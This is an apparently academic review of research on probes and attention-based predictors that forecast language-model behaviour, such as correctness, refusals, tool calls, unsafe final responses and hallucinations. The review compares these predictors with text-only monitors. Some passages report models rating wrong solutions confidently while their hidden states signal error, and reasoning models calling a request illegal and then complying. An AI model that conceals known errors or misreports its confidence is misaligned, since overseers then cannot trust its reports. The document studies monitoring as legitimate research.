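### Choosing a layer and a token

A probe can miss a signal if it reads the wrong layer or token. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, fitting a separate probe at every second layer of small models and every fourth layer of large ones. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and scores levelled off about halfway through the model. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best layer also depends on what the probe predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Structured but Silent* found that layer 7 was best for detecting that a request needs a calculation, and layer 16 for detecting that it would change something in the outside world.

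The choice of token matters as much. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tried predicting the model's answer from the hidden state at each token of the question, using a reading-comprehension benchmark. Predictions from the first quarter of the question were nearly random, and accuracy jumped at the last few tokens, where the states can draw on nearly the whole question.

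Trying many layers and tokens makes it likely that one of them will look good by chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 questions only for choosing the layer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, chose the layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation on 100 mathematics problems. Each fifth of the problems was tested in turn after fitting on the other four fifths. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on 200 new problems. With so few problems, the cross-validated AUROC can also be too low. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.703 to 0.811 on new problems.

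### Controls for a probe

A probe may score well because it has learned the task by itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept the labels the same in the training and test data, and trained a probe to predict them from hidden states. A probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on random labels has enough capacity to learn almost any labelling, so the 95 percent is weak evidence about the language model.

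Another control replaces the language model with an untrained copy that has the same architecture but random weights. The copy still gives each token its own vector and mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones, so a probe can recover a good deal about which words are in the prompt. For labels closely tied to vocabulary, such as the genre of a passage, a probe on the untrained copy would probably score almost as well as one on the trained model. If it does, little of the probe's score on the trained model depends on what that model learned.

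The most important control for forecasting is a predictor that uses only the text. For a fair comparison, it needs the same input as the language model, including the question, and as many labelled examples as the probe. It also needs to interpret the text well enough, because a word-count classifier can rule out vocabulary cues but can't check a calculation.

### Forecasts before the answer begins

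Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six open models open-ended questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can get those right by luck. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the states for questions the model answered correctly (μ₁) and the states for questions it got wrong (μ₀), and use the difference as a direction:

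w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the state lies on the "correct" side of the midpoint. The probe worked reliably with as few as 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from about 48,500.

The main competitor was a logistic regression on an OpenAI text embedding of the question with 3,072 numbers. Both predictors learned from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and then faced five other collections without retraining. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models:

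| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Question embedding | Models for which the probe did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training source) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 5 of 6 |
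| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 2 of 6 |

The embedding usually did better on trivia, but the probe was far ahead on most of the new data. This is good evidence that the hidden states hold something more general than the topic of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the question's surface meaning does not carry the signal, but their comparison changes both the input and the fitting method. The probe is a difference of averages, while the logistic regression on the embeddings has 3,072 adjustable weights and can more easily fit peculiarities of the trivia collection. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, beat the probe on trivia for all six models but did worse than the logistic regression in 27 of 30 tests on new data. Flexibility evidently hurt transfer, so some of the probe's robustness may come from its simplicity.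 Computing a difference of averages on the embeddings would show how much of it does.

The trivia probes did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" but were close to useless on GSM8K, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Probes fitted on GSM8K had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia probes, so the states contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probes use. Thresholds often failed to transfer even where the ranking did. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on the city questions, but with the threshold chosen on trivia its accuracy was 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a probe fitted on the city questions.

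The direction seems to measure something like the model's familiarity with the subject. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest, although the training labels just marked these answers as wrong. For Mistral 7B, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest among correct answers. A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, but the model's answer was off by ten years. The study's only other competitor was the model's own stated confidence, which was usually weak, though it beat the probe on simple arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B (0.913 to 0.835). A language-model monitor that estimated how obscure each question is would have been a harder test, because readers with general knowledge can also judge how famous a subject is.

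Ashok and May predict behaviour that may appear only at the end of a long output. They have Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before it answers, and train a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to forecast the answer. The probe declines to predict when its confidence is below a threshold, and the model then writes its explanation as usual. They use validation data to find the lowest threshold above which at least 90 percent of forecasts are right. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the probe was confident enough to predict the answer to 37 percent of questions on average.

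Using the probe's forecast whenever the probe was confident reduced the computation needed to generate answers by an average of 65 percent across 27 text-classification datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. For multiple-choice questions and sentiment only, Ashok and May then tried probes trained and calibrated on other datasets of the same kind. These reduced computation by an average of 81 percent, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The guarantee behind the confidence level holds only when the validation data resemble the test data, so on a new dataset the probe may be confident more often than it should be.

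The same method gave early warnings of other behaviours, but how often the probe was confident varied widely. When predicting whether the model would refuse a request, it was confident in 83 percent of cases, in a collection that mixes malicious and harmless prompts. When predicting whether the model would decline to answer unanswerable questions, it was confident in 44 percent of cases in one collection and 15 percent in another. For predicting low-confidence answers, the figure was about 4 percent. The probe was therefore confident most often where the prompt's wording reveals the most about what the model will do, and a reader could probably predict many of those refusals too.

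Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge it would need to recognise the error. That seems hard to reconcile with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' success on trivia. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, because they make a model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions depend less on what it knows.

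Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes forecast tool calls before the first token of reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90. During the reasoning, the AUROC dipped about 5 percent of the way in and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The forecasts before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning seldom reversed the initial tendency. But a reader could forecast many of these decisions from the prompt, because some prompts list no tools and one of the two benchmarks includes many requests that none of the available tools fits.

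They also changed the model's states as it wrote. They subtracted the average state before other responses from the average state before a tool call, then added a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's states. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the vector added it set the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, the intervention reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The tool-call vector can therefore influence the decision, so it isn't merely a correlate of the prompt's wording. The experiment doesn't show whether a predictor given only the text would have forecast the decision equally well.

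### Forecasts while the model reasons

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared how well probes and human and machine readers predict whether a reasoning model's final response will be safe. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models whose additional training in mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. The reasoning in this task is often misleading, since a model may write that a request is illegal and then provide the instructions anyway.

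To get examples, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model write its final response from that point. A classifier supplied with each benchmark labelled the response. The probe used the last layer's state at the end of the latest sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. Since most responses were unsafe, they treated safe responses as the positive class and reported

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

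where the precision P is the share of "safe" predictions that are right, and the recall R is the share of safe responses that the predictor finds. The table shows F1, in percent, for s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, on three collections of harmful requests:

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano as monitor | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
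| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier applied to the whole reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

Seven graduate students in computer science did no better than the machine readers. On 60 examples, those who had studied 100 labelled cases averaged an F1 of 52 percent, and those who had seen none averaged 57 percent. In interviews, the students said they relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", cues that had no consistent connection with the outcome. A probe trained on the same 100 cases did better than both groups and better than the full GPT-4.1 with those cases in its prompt. Sixty examples is a small test, but the larger comparison supports the same conclusion.

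The probe's advantage is less clear when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold. This area averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of positives. On StrongReject, Chan and colleagues also tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe scored 52.7 percent for the Qwen version and 54.2 percent for the Llama version, while a harmfulness classifier that rated the reasoning by its worst paragraph scored 53.2 and 61.1 percent. The probe still had the higher F1, by 13.5 and 5.6 points. The harmfulness classifiers were trained to rate harmful text in general and had no threshold fitted to this task, so part of the probe's lead in F1 for these models probably comes from a better threshold. For s1.1-7B, the probe led clearly on both measures.

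Before the reasoning started, the probe's F1 for s1.1-7B was already about 50 percent from the request alone, and it rose steadily to between 75 and 80 percent by the end of the reasoning. After 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, with another 50 still to come, probes could forecast the outcome with an F1 of 50 to 60 percent. Probes trained only on complete reasoning made these forecasts better than probes trained for each distance. Kortukov and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes trained on final answers were poor at forecasting. In Chan's experiment, even the complete reasoning came before the response, so probes trained on it had still learned to forecast.

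*Reasoning Theater* tracks when a multiple-choice answer becomes predictable during the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, an attention probe identified DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer 88.0 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the response. A linear probe on a single token was right 31.9 percent of the time, barely above chance. The paper attributes this gap to the model updating its current answer at particular tokens rather than maintaining it at every token, so a probe has to pool over many tokens to find it. Ashok and May succeeded with a single token, but they always used the last token of the prompt, whereas this linear probe had to work anywhere in a long chain of thought.

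As a control, the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, and its score fell to 28.2 percent. This test is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, which assigns random labels to words that recur in the test data, so that a high score reveals a probe with too much capacity. Here the random labels belong to whole questions and can't carry over to new ones, so any classifier would score near chance, however powerful it was. The result makes an error in the set-up less likely, but it can't rule out that the probe is partly answering the question itself.

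A language-model monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the same reasoning as text. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was far more accurate than the monitor at the start, but the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable gradually, and the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose at almost the same pace. The paper concludes that on easy questions the model often commits to an answer early and then writes reasoning that does not affect that choice.

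That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment was not designed to test what a reader could predict. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" until the reasoning leaned towards an option, so it was bound to score badly at the start. A capable reader who answered an easy exam question themselves would often choose the same option as DeepSeek-R1. Interrupting the model and making it answer also revealed its choice early on, so output confidence contains this signal too.

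The early forecasts are useful regardless of how well a reader could predict the answer from the text. When DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was stopped once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, the model kept 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68 percent fewer tokens. Without retraining, the same probe identified the model's eventual answer 67.8 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 50.7 percent for GPT-OSS. Further training on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference.

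### Errors in the first reasoning step

Yuan and colleagues make the boldest claim for hidden states, that models internally detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. They had nine models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps and trained linear probes to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the solution had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

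A probe on the hidden state at the end of the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, while a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that step had 0.590. Yuan and colleagues call the difference of 0.197 a concealment gap and attribute it to information that is in the hidden states but not in the text.

The size of the probe's advantage over the text classifier is uncertain. The probe's score of 0.787 comes from 89 solutions and has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840. The comparison with the text classifier repeats that score but gives a sample size of 200, so the two scores may not come from the same solutions. The text classifier's score has no interval. With about equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, its standard error would be roughly 0.04 for 200 solutions and 0.06 for 89. If the two scores' errors were independent, the gap between them would have a standard error of about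 0.07 or 0.08. The gap is probably real, but it could be below 0.1 or above 0.3. On the same 89 solutions, a probe at the end of the whole solution scored only 0.800, well short of 0.953. The claim that the first step already gives 98 percent of full performance uses 0.800 as full performance.

The two predictors also had different inputs. The text classifier received only the words of the first step, while the hidden state at the end of that step could also reflect the problem, which the model had already processed. A problem's wording often reveals that it is hard, as Kazei's question-only classifiers showed for factual questions, so a text classifier that also received the problem might close much of the gap. Word counts are also poorly suited to mathematics. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model computes the weekly total as 260 × 30.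 Yuan and colleagues write that no surface cue distinguishes this solution from a correct one, but a reader who knows that a week has seven days can see the mistake in the text, and a language-model monitor could too.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the probe's average error score was 0.481 for the wrong solutions and 0.278 for the correct ones, a gap that difficulty can't explain. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.55 for this model but only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. The comparison also uses complete solutions, in which the error is already written down, so it doesn't support the claim about the first step.

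The probe was not good at choosing among several attempts, as a probe that could spot wrong solutions should be. With 12 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-3B got 62 percent of problems right when the probe chose the attempt and 75 percent when the most common answer was used. At least one attempt was right for 88 percent of problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, choosing with the probe got 70 percent right, slightly below the 72 percent from choosing at random.

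A likely explanation is that the probe was trained on one solution to each of 100 problems, so its training data never included both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. As with the code-correctness predictors that Campos and colleagues tested, much of its AUROC may come from recognising hard problems, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at one problem. Majority voting also has the advantage of using the agreement among all 12 attempts, while the probe scores each one separately.

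Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing the hidden states. Subtracting the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 3 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points. Mixing in an equal share of states from a correct solution made the output incoherent and reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero. Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking it to revise only the wrong ones raised accuracy by just 1 point.

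They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The failures support a narrower conclusion, that these particular interventions don't repair reasoning. Replacing a state with one from a different solution disrupts everything else the state contains, so incoherent output is weak evidence about the error signal. One variant, which subtracted the error direction on problems with mixed outcomes, did raise the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. Those percentages would fit 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

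The probe trained on mathematics also had little success on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. A probe trained on ARC reached 0.69 for the 7B model but just 0.54 for the 3B model, so only the 7B result is clearly a failure of transfer.

### Misleading wording and unwritten events

*Structured but Silent* uses a better text baseline and a test set designed so that shallow reading fails. The task is to predict whether a request needs information from outside, whether it needs some processing of that information, and whether it needs a change in the outside world. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes at the last token of the prompt got all three labels right on 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 ordinary test queries.

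Another 220 queries contain misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The answer is in the query, although the title suggests that the model must look up live data. On these queries the probes beat the best text classifier by 19.6 to 23.6 percentage points. The text classifiers used word counts, character sequences or a sentence embedding, and they were trained on the same queries as the probes, so the probes' advantage can't come from extra labels.

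This is strong evidence that hidden states contain information beyond vocabulary and general topic. It doesn't show that they contain information missing from the text, because the labels are defined by what the query means. The researchers kept only misleading queries whose labels Claude Sonnet 5 could predict from the text alone, and which passed other checks, so a strong model can label them without access to hidden states. The labels also describe what a request requires, which may differ from what the model does. When asked to classify the ordinary queries in words, the models were much less accurate than the probes, so prompting a model of this size is a poor substitute for probing it.

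Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested forecasts of the next events in a story, which no prompt determines. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and marked whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story's world. An event could change more than one. Three human annotators checked the events in a sample of 30 stories, and a majority accepted 92 percent of them.

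At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the types of later events. Jung and colleagues compared it with linear classifiers on embeddings of the story so far, either of the whole text at once or averaged over its events. The embeddings left out the prompt, but this didn't hurt the classifiers because every story had the same prompt. The measure was average precision, which, like the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when the true cases are ranked first.

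For the next event, the probes beat the better of the two embeddings by a statistically significant margin in all four models (0.04 for Qwen and 0.08 to 0.09 for the others). For the second event ahead and beyond, the probes still predicted event types better than the base rate for at least four events, but they no longer had a significant advantage over both embeddings, so the text seemed to support these forecasts about as well. Jung and colleagues point out that even the next-event result is only an advantage over particular embeddings and linear classifiers, and a better reader might find the same information in the story.

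They also added the probe's direction for relationship events to the hidden states of OLMo, one of the four models, the whole time it wrote new stories. At high strengths this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but it also made the writing somewhat worse. The same method gave no comparable control over Gemma, whose hidden states had produced the most accurate forecasts.

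## The case for reading attention patterns

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token, but not what those tokens are about. If a model puts 80 percent of its attention on a supplied document, the figure is the same whether the document is a contract or a recipe. Hidden states also encode the topic, so a probe trained on them can easily come to rely on it. A predictor trained on attention weights has fewer chances to learn this shortcut, so it may keep working when the topic changes.

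Researchers have mostly tested this idea on hallucinated claims about a supplied document. A model presumably draws heavily on the document when summarising it, but may draw more on the words it has just written when making something up. Attention weights directly measure how much the model draws on each.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues built a detector on this difference in *Lookback Lens* (2024). An attention head is the part of a layer that computes one set of attention weights. For each head and each new token, they calculate

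lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context is the head's average attention weight per token of the context, which is the prompt including the document. A_new is its average weight per token of the text written so far. Suppose the context has 100 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the context and 0.2 on the new text. The averages are 0.008 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.01), or about 0.44. If the head instead puts 0.4 on the context and 0.6 on the new text, the averages are 0.004 and 0.03, and the ratio is about 0.12. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, however long the document is.

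Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token gets 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and combines the averages in a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe.

Chuang and colleagues reported that the detector transferred between tasks. When they trained it on question answering and tested it on news summaries, its AUROC was 0.661, compared with 0.530 for a text classifier that judges whether one passage implies another. In the opposite direction, the AUROCs were 0.660 and 0.649. They also reported that a detector trained on a 7-billion-parameter model worked on a 13-billion-parameter one without retraining.

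In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) could reproduce the transfer between tasks in only one direction. They retrained the detector with their own prompts and tested it on two collections for each new task. Trained on questions and tested on summaries, it scored 0.643 and 0.681, about the same as before. In the other direction it scored 0.523 and 0.521, barely above chance, and the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released scored 0.506 on both collections.

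A likely reason is that the ratio counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. A new task has different instructions, which can change the ratio even if the model uses the document in the same way. Attention features may be less sensitive to topic than hidden states, but they can still vary with the format of the prompt.

### Attention to the document alone

Matys and colleagues therefore use only the attention that falls on the document. Their simplest feature is the sum of a head's weights over the document's tokens. In the first example, this sum would be 0.8 if the document were the whole context. Another feature, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much a head's distribution over the document differs from the average distribution of the heads in its layer.

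The sum needs a correction for length, because attention spreads over more tokens as the answer grows and the document's share tends to fall, whether or not the model is hallucinating. To account for this, Matys and colleagues give the classifier the document's share of all tokens as an extra feature. They also take each token's features from the next step, because the attention weights a model computes while choosing a token don't depend on which token it chooses.

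They tested four models on two collections of questions and two of news articles. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated tokens in each response, and a window of eight tokens counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one of them. The hidden-state classifiers used the average state over the same window. The table shows AUROC for Llama-2 7B after a change of task:

| Predictor | Questions to XSum summaries | Questions to CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Summaries to HotpotQA questions | Summaries to Natural Questions |
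|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 24 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Summed attention to the document | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

On new collections for the same task, summed attention and the layer-24 state scored almost the same (0.723 and 0.717 for questions, 0.706 and 0.700 for summaries). Attention's advantage appeared when the task changed, as the argument implies. The hidden-state classifier had also fitted its training collection much more closely, scoring 0.945 in cross-validation on questions, compared with 0.799 for attention.

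The result mostly holds for the other models. Across four models and four changes of task, the attention classifier beat the best of three hidden-state classifiers, each using a different layer, in 13 of 16 comparisons. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier using the last layer's hidden states scored 0.316 when it moved from summaries to HotpotQA, which means it tended to rank supported text as more suspicious than hallucinated text. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B on the same transfer, where hidden states scored 0.860 and attention scored 0.766.

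The 13 wins overstate the advantage somewhat, because Matys and colleagues tried several ways of choosing heads and reported the one that did best on average over the test collections, including the new tasks. With all heads included, attention won 10 of the 16 comparisons, and summed attention for Llama-2 scored 0.582 on XSum, below the hidden state's 0.625. Choosing the best hidden-state layer for each test also uses the test results, so the count of 10, if anything, slightly understates attention's advantage. The remaining advantage is modest, and a more strongly regularised probe might have reduced it further.

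### Between English and Arabic

A change of language is a harder test. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. It also used HalluScore, an independent Arabic benchmark that includes cultural, religious and mathematical questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and its labels agreed with a human annotator's on 91 percent of 180 answers.

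A small neural network received three groups of features from each complete answer. The probability features summarised how confident the language model was from token to token. For the other two groups, Alansari and colleagues took every second layer and compared each with the next one selected. They calculated how similar the two layers' hidden states were and how far apart they were as distributions, then averaged both numbers over the answer. They did the same with the attention weights. In a model with 32 layers, each of these two groups has 30 numbers.

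The hidden-state features measure change between layers, and a probe that uses the thousands of components of a hidden state might transfer better or worse. The attention features differ from lookback ratios because they don't separate the question from the answer. The comparison is fair because both sets of features are summaries with the same form, but it is narrower than a comparison of hidden states with attention in general.

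The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models and all directions of transfer:

| Test condition | All features | Hidden states | Attention | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and language | 0.715 | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| New language, same questions | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.578 |
| New dataset, both in Arabic | 0.687 | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.606 |
| New dataset and language | 0.619 | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.542 |

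When Alansari and colleagues trained and tested predictors on the same language version of TruthfulQA, those using hidden states averaged 0.702 and those using attention averaged 0.672. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, scores fell by about 15 points for hidden states and 6 for attention. In this cross-language test, attention alone did about as well as all the features together.

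Most of this result comes from one model, SILMA 9B, an Arabic-optimised version of Gemma 2. Its hidden-state features scored 0.324 from English to Arabic and 0.426 in the other direction, both worse than guessing, while attention scored 0.707 and 0.638. The combined classifier was also worse than guessing. For the other five models, hidden states and attention did about equally well across languages, averaging 0.592 and 0.599, and all features together beat attention alone by about 4 points.

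When the dataset changed within Arabic, the attention features scored 0.585, much worse than the full set's 0.687. They averaged 0.584 on the same two Arabic test sets even when the training and test data came from the same dataset, so the change of dataset didn't cause the weakness. These particular features contained little information about hallucination in Arabic.

The HalluScore results are also noisy because the models hallucinated on almost every question. Phi-4-mini's F1 score equals what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if only 9 were free of hallucination. An AUROC that depends on how nine answers are ranked can change a lot by chance. That may be why the combined classifier did better on HalluScore after training on Arabic TruthfulQA (0.718) than after training on HalluScore itself (0.570). The paper's significance tests compare six training runs on the same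 test answers, so they don't account for this uncertainty.

The results across languages also depend on an adjustment that a deployed detector couldn't always make. Alansari and colleagues noticed that token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic, so they mapped each feature to a standard normal distribution by rank, separately for the training and test data. This needs no labels, but it does require a collection of answers in the new language before the detector can score any of them. It also removes any overall shift in a feature between languages, and such shifts are one of the main reasons predictors fail. The scores for attention and hidden states both benefit from this.

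### Comparisons that favour hidden states, or both

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking. They gave a Gemma 2 model documents, each followed by a sentence that was either supported by the document or hallucinated. They then used a linear probe on the hidden state at the sentence's last token to classify the sentence. The probe's F1 score was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens.

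The gap was larger on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe had an F1 of 0.75, while Lookback Lens had 0.48, below the 0.66 of a simple measure of word overlap. Lookback Lens may do poorly here because attention weights indicate which words the model used but not what it computed from them. A model that reads about the haircut may well draw heavily on the word "bald", but it would do the same if the sentence were consistent with the man's baldness. Even the probe's score is modest, since flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of them are contradictory.

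O'Neill and colleagues also moved the detectors between the two news collections without retraining. The probe lost very little accuracy, Lookback Lens transferred to some extent, and word overlap fell from 0.78 on CNN/Daily Mail to 0.42 on XSum. This is a mild shift, because the same procedure produced the hallucinations in both collections. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the supported sentences under one instruction and the hallucinated ones under another, so a probe could learn traces of the instructions that natural errors would lack. Gemma processed sentences it hadn't written, so the attention patterns may differ from those of a model generating its own hallucinations.

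O'Neill and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the probe's score by multiplying the part's output by the score's sensitivity to it. The contributions of individual attention heads varied around zero, and the heads with the largest contributions differed between datasets. The feed-forward blocks' contributions were consistent across all three datasets, positive in layers 7 and 8 and negative in layer 9. They conclude that attention isn't a stable source of this signal. But they analyzed a probe on hidden states, and a classifier trained on the attention weights themselves might use different heads. Matys and colleagues' results suggest that some combinations of heads do transfer.

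Volodichev and colleagues compared hidden states and attention more evenly when they built a detector for another model's answers. For the same four Qwen3 readers and three benchmarks, including the filtered version of HaluBench, they compressed the hidden states of one middle layer to 64 numbers. For attention, they averaged the weight from the answer's tokens to each earlier token, kept the largest values for every head, and compressed these to 64 numbers as well.

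Attention alone had a higher F1 score than hidden states alone in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but its average lead over all 12 was only about 0.01. A much smaller set of seven attention statistics scored higher than hidden states in only 2. In every combination, the best classifier included attention features, often together with hidden states. With the 8-billion-parameter reader on HaluBench, for example, hidden states scored 0.742, attention 0.768, and the two together 0.791. But many of the individual gains from adding attention were too small to be statistically significant. The scores show that the two signals complement each other, but the training and test data came from the same benchmark in each case, so they don't show which signal is more robust to a change of data.

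Volodichev and colleagues also removed a practical obstacle. The attention weights for a single 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte of memory for a text of 4,000 tokens, and this grows with the square of the length. Most current software avoids storing them by using FlashAttention, which processes the weights in small blocks and discards each block after use. Matys and colleagues' detector can't run with FlashAttention because it needs the stored weights.

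The solution is to keep running totals. To find the share of attention on the prompt, for instance, the modified software adds up the unnormalised weights on prompt tokens as it processes each block, then divides that sum by the total for all tokens. Collecting the statistics for five published detectors increased Qwen3-8B's processing time by 16 percent for texts of 2,000 tokens and by 1.4 percent for texts of 35,000.

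### Forecasting runaway reasoning

All of these detectors find hallucinations in text that a model has already produced, even those that can run while it is still writing. O'Neill and colleagues compare text, hidden states and attention patterns on new data, but only for finished sentences. None of these papers compares how well all three predict the same later behaviour when the data changes.

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use attention to predict early in a run whether a reasoning model will waste its token budget. They sort complete runs into direct answers, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Excessive reflection means more than five rounds of reconsideration that add little, and looping means repeating the same words until the run reaches the token limit. They give each prefix of a run the label of the complete run,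 so the classifier has to predict how the run will end.

The classifier uses only three features. One is the trend in how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. The paper describes this as the prompt's share, although its formula adds up the attention on the output. Since the two shares add up to one, the choice only reverses the sign of the trend. Another feature compares how the model attends to words that occur in both places:

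similarity = 1 − ½ Σ_v |q_prompt(v) − q_output(v)|

Here q_prompt(v) is word v's share of the attention on the prompt, and q_output(v) is its share of the attention on the output. If "apples" has a share of 0.6 in the prompt and 0.5 in the output, and "grams" has shares of 0.4 and 0.5, the similarity is 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for looping and 0.12 for excessive reflection. The remaining feature is the logarithm of the number of tokens written so far.

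Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on five reasoning models, and it identified the right category for 89.8 percent of runs on average. The training data came from four sources, one for each category: easy mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and two kinds of adversarial prompt. The classifier was also tested on five sources it had not been trained on. It was right for 96 to 100 percent of runs on four of them, including questions with a missing premise that led models into loops, and for 48 to 68 percent on the fifth, a set of econometrics questions.

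Each category comes from a single source, so it is hard to tell what the classifier has learned. It could score well by recognising the type of prompt, and runs in which an attack failed suggest that it sometimes does. One attack, Recur, tries to provoke excessive reflection by asking the model to explain why an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues relabelled runs as normal if the attack produced no loop. For the three Qwen-based models with such runs, the classifier labelled about 18 percent of them correctly for one model and none for the other two.

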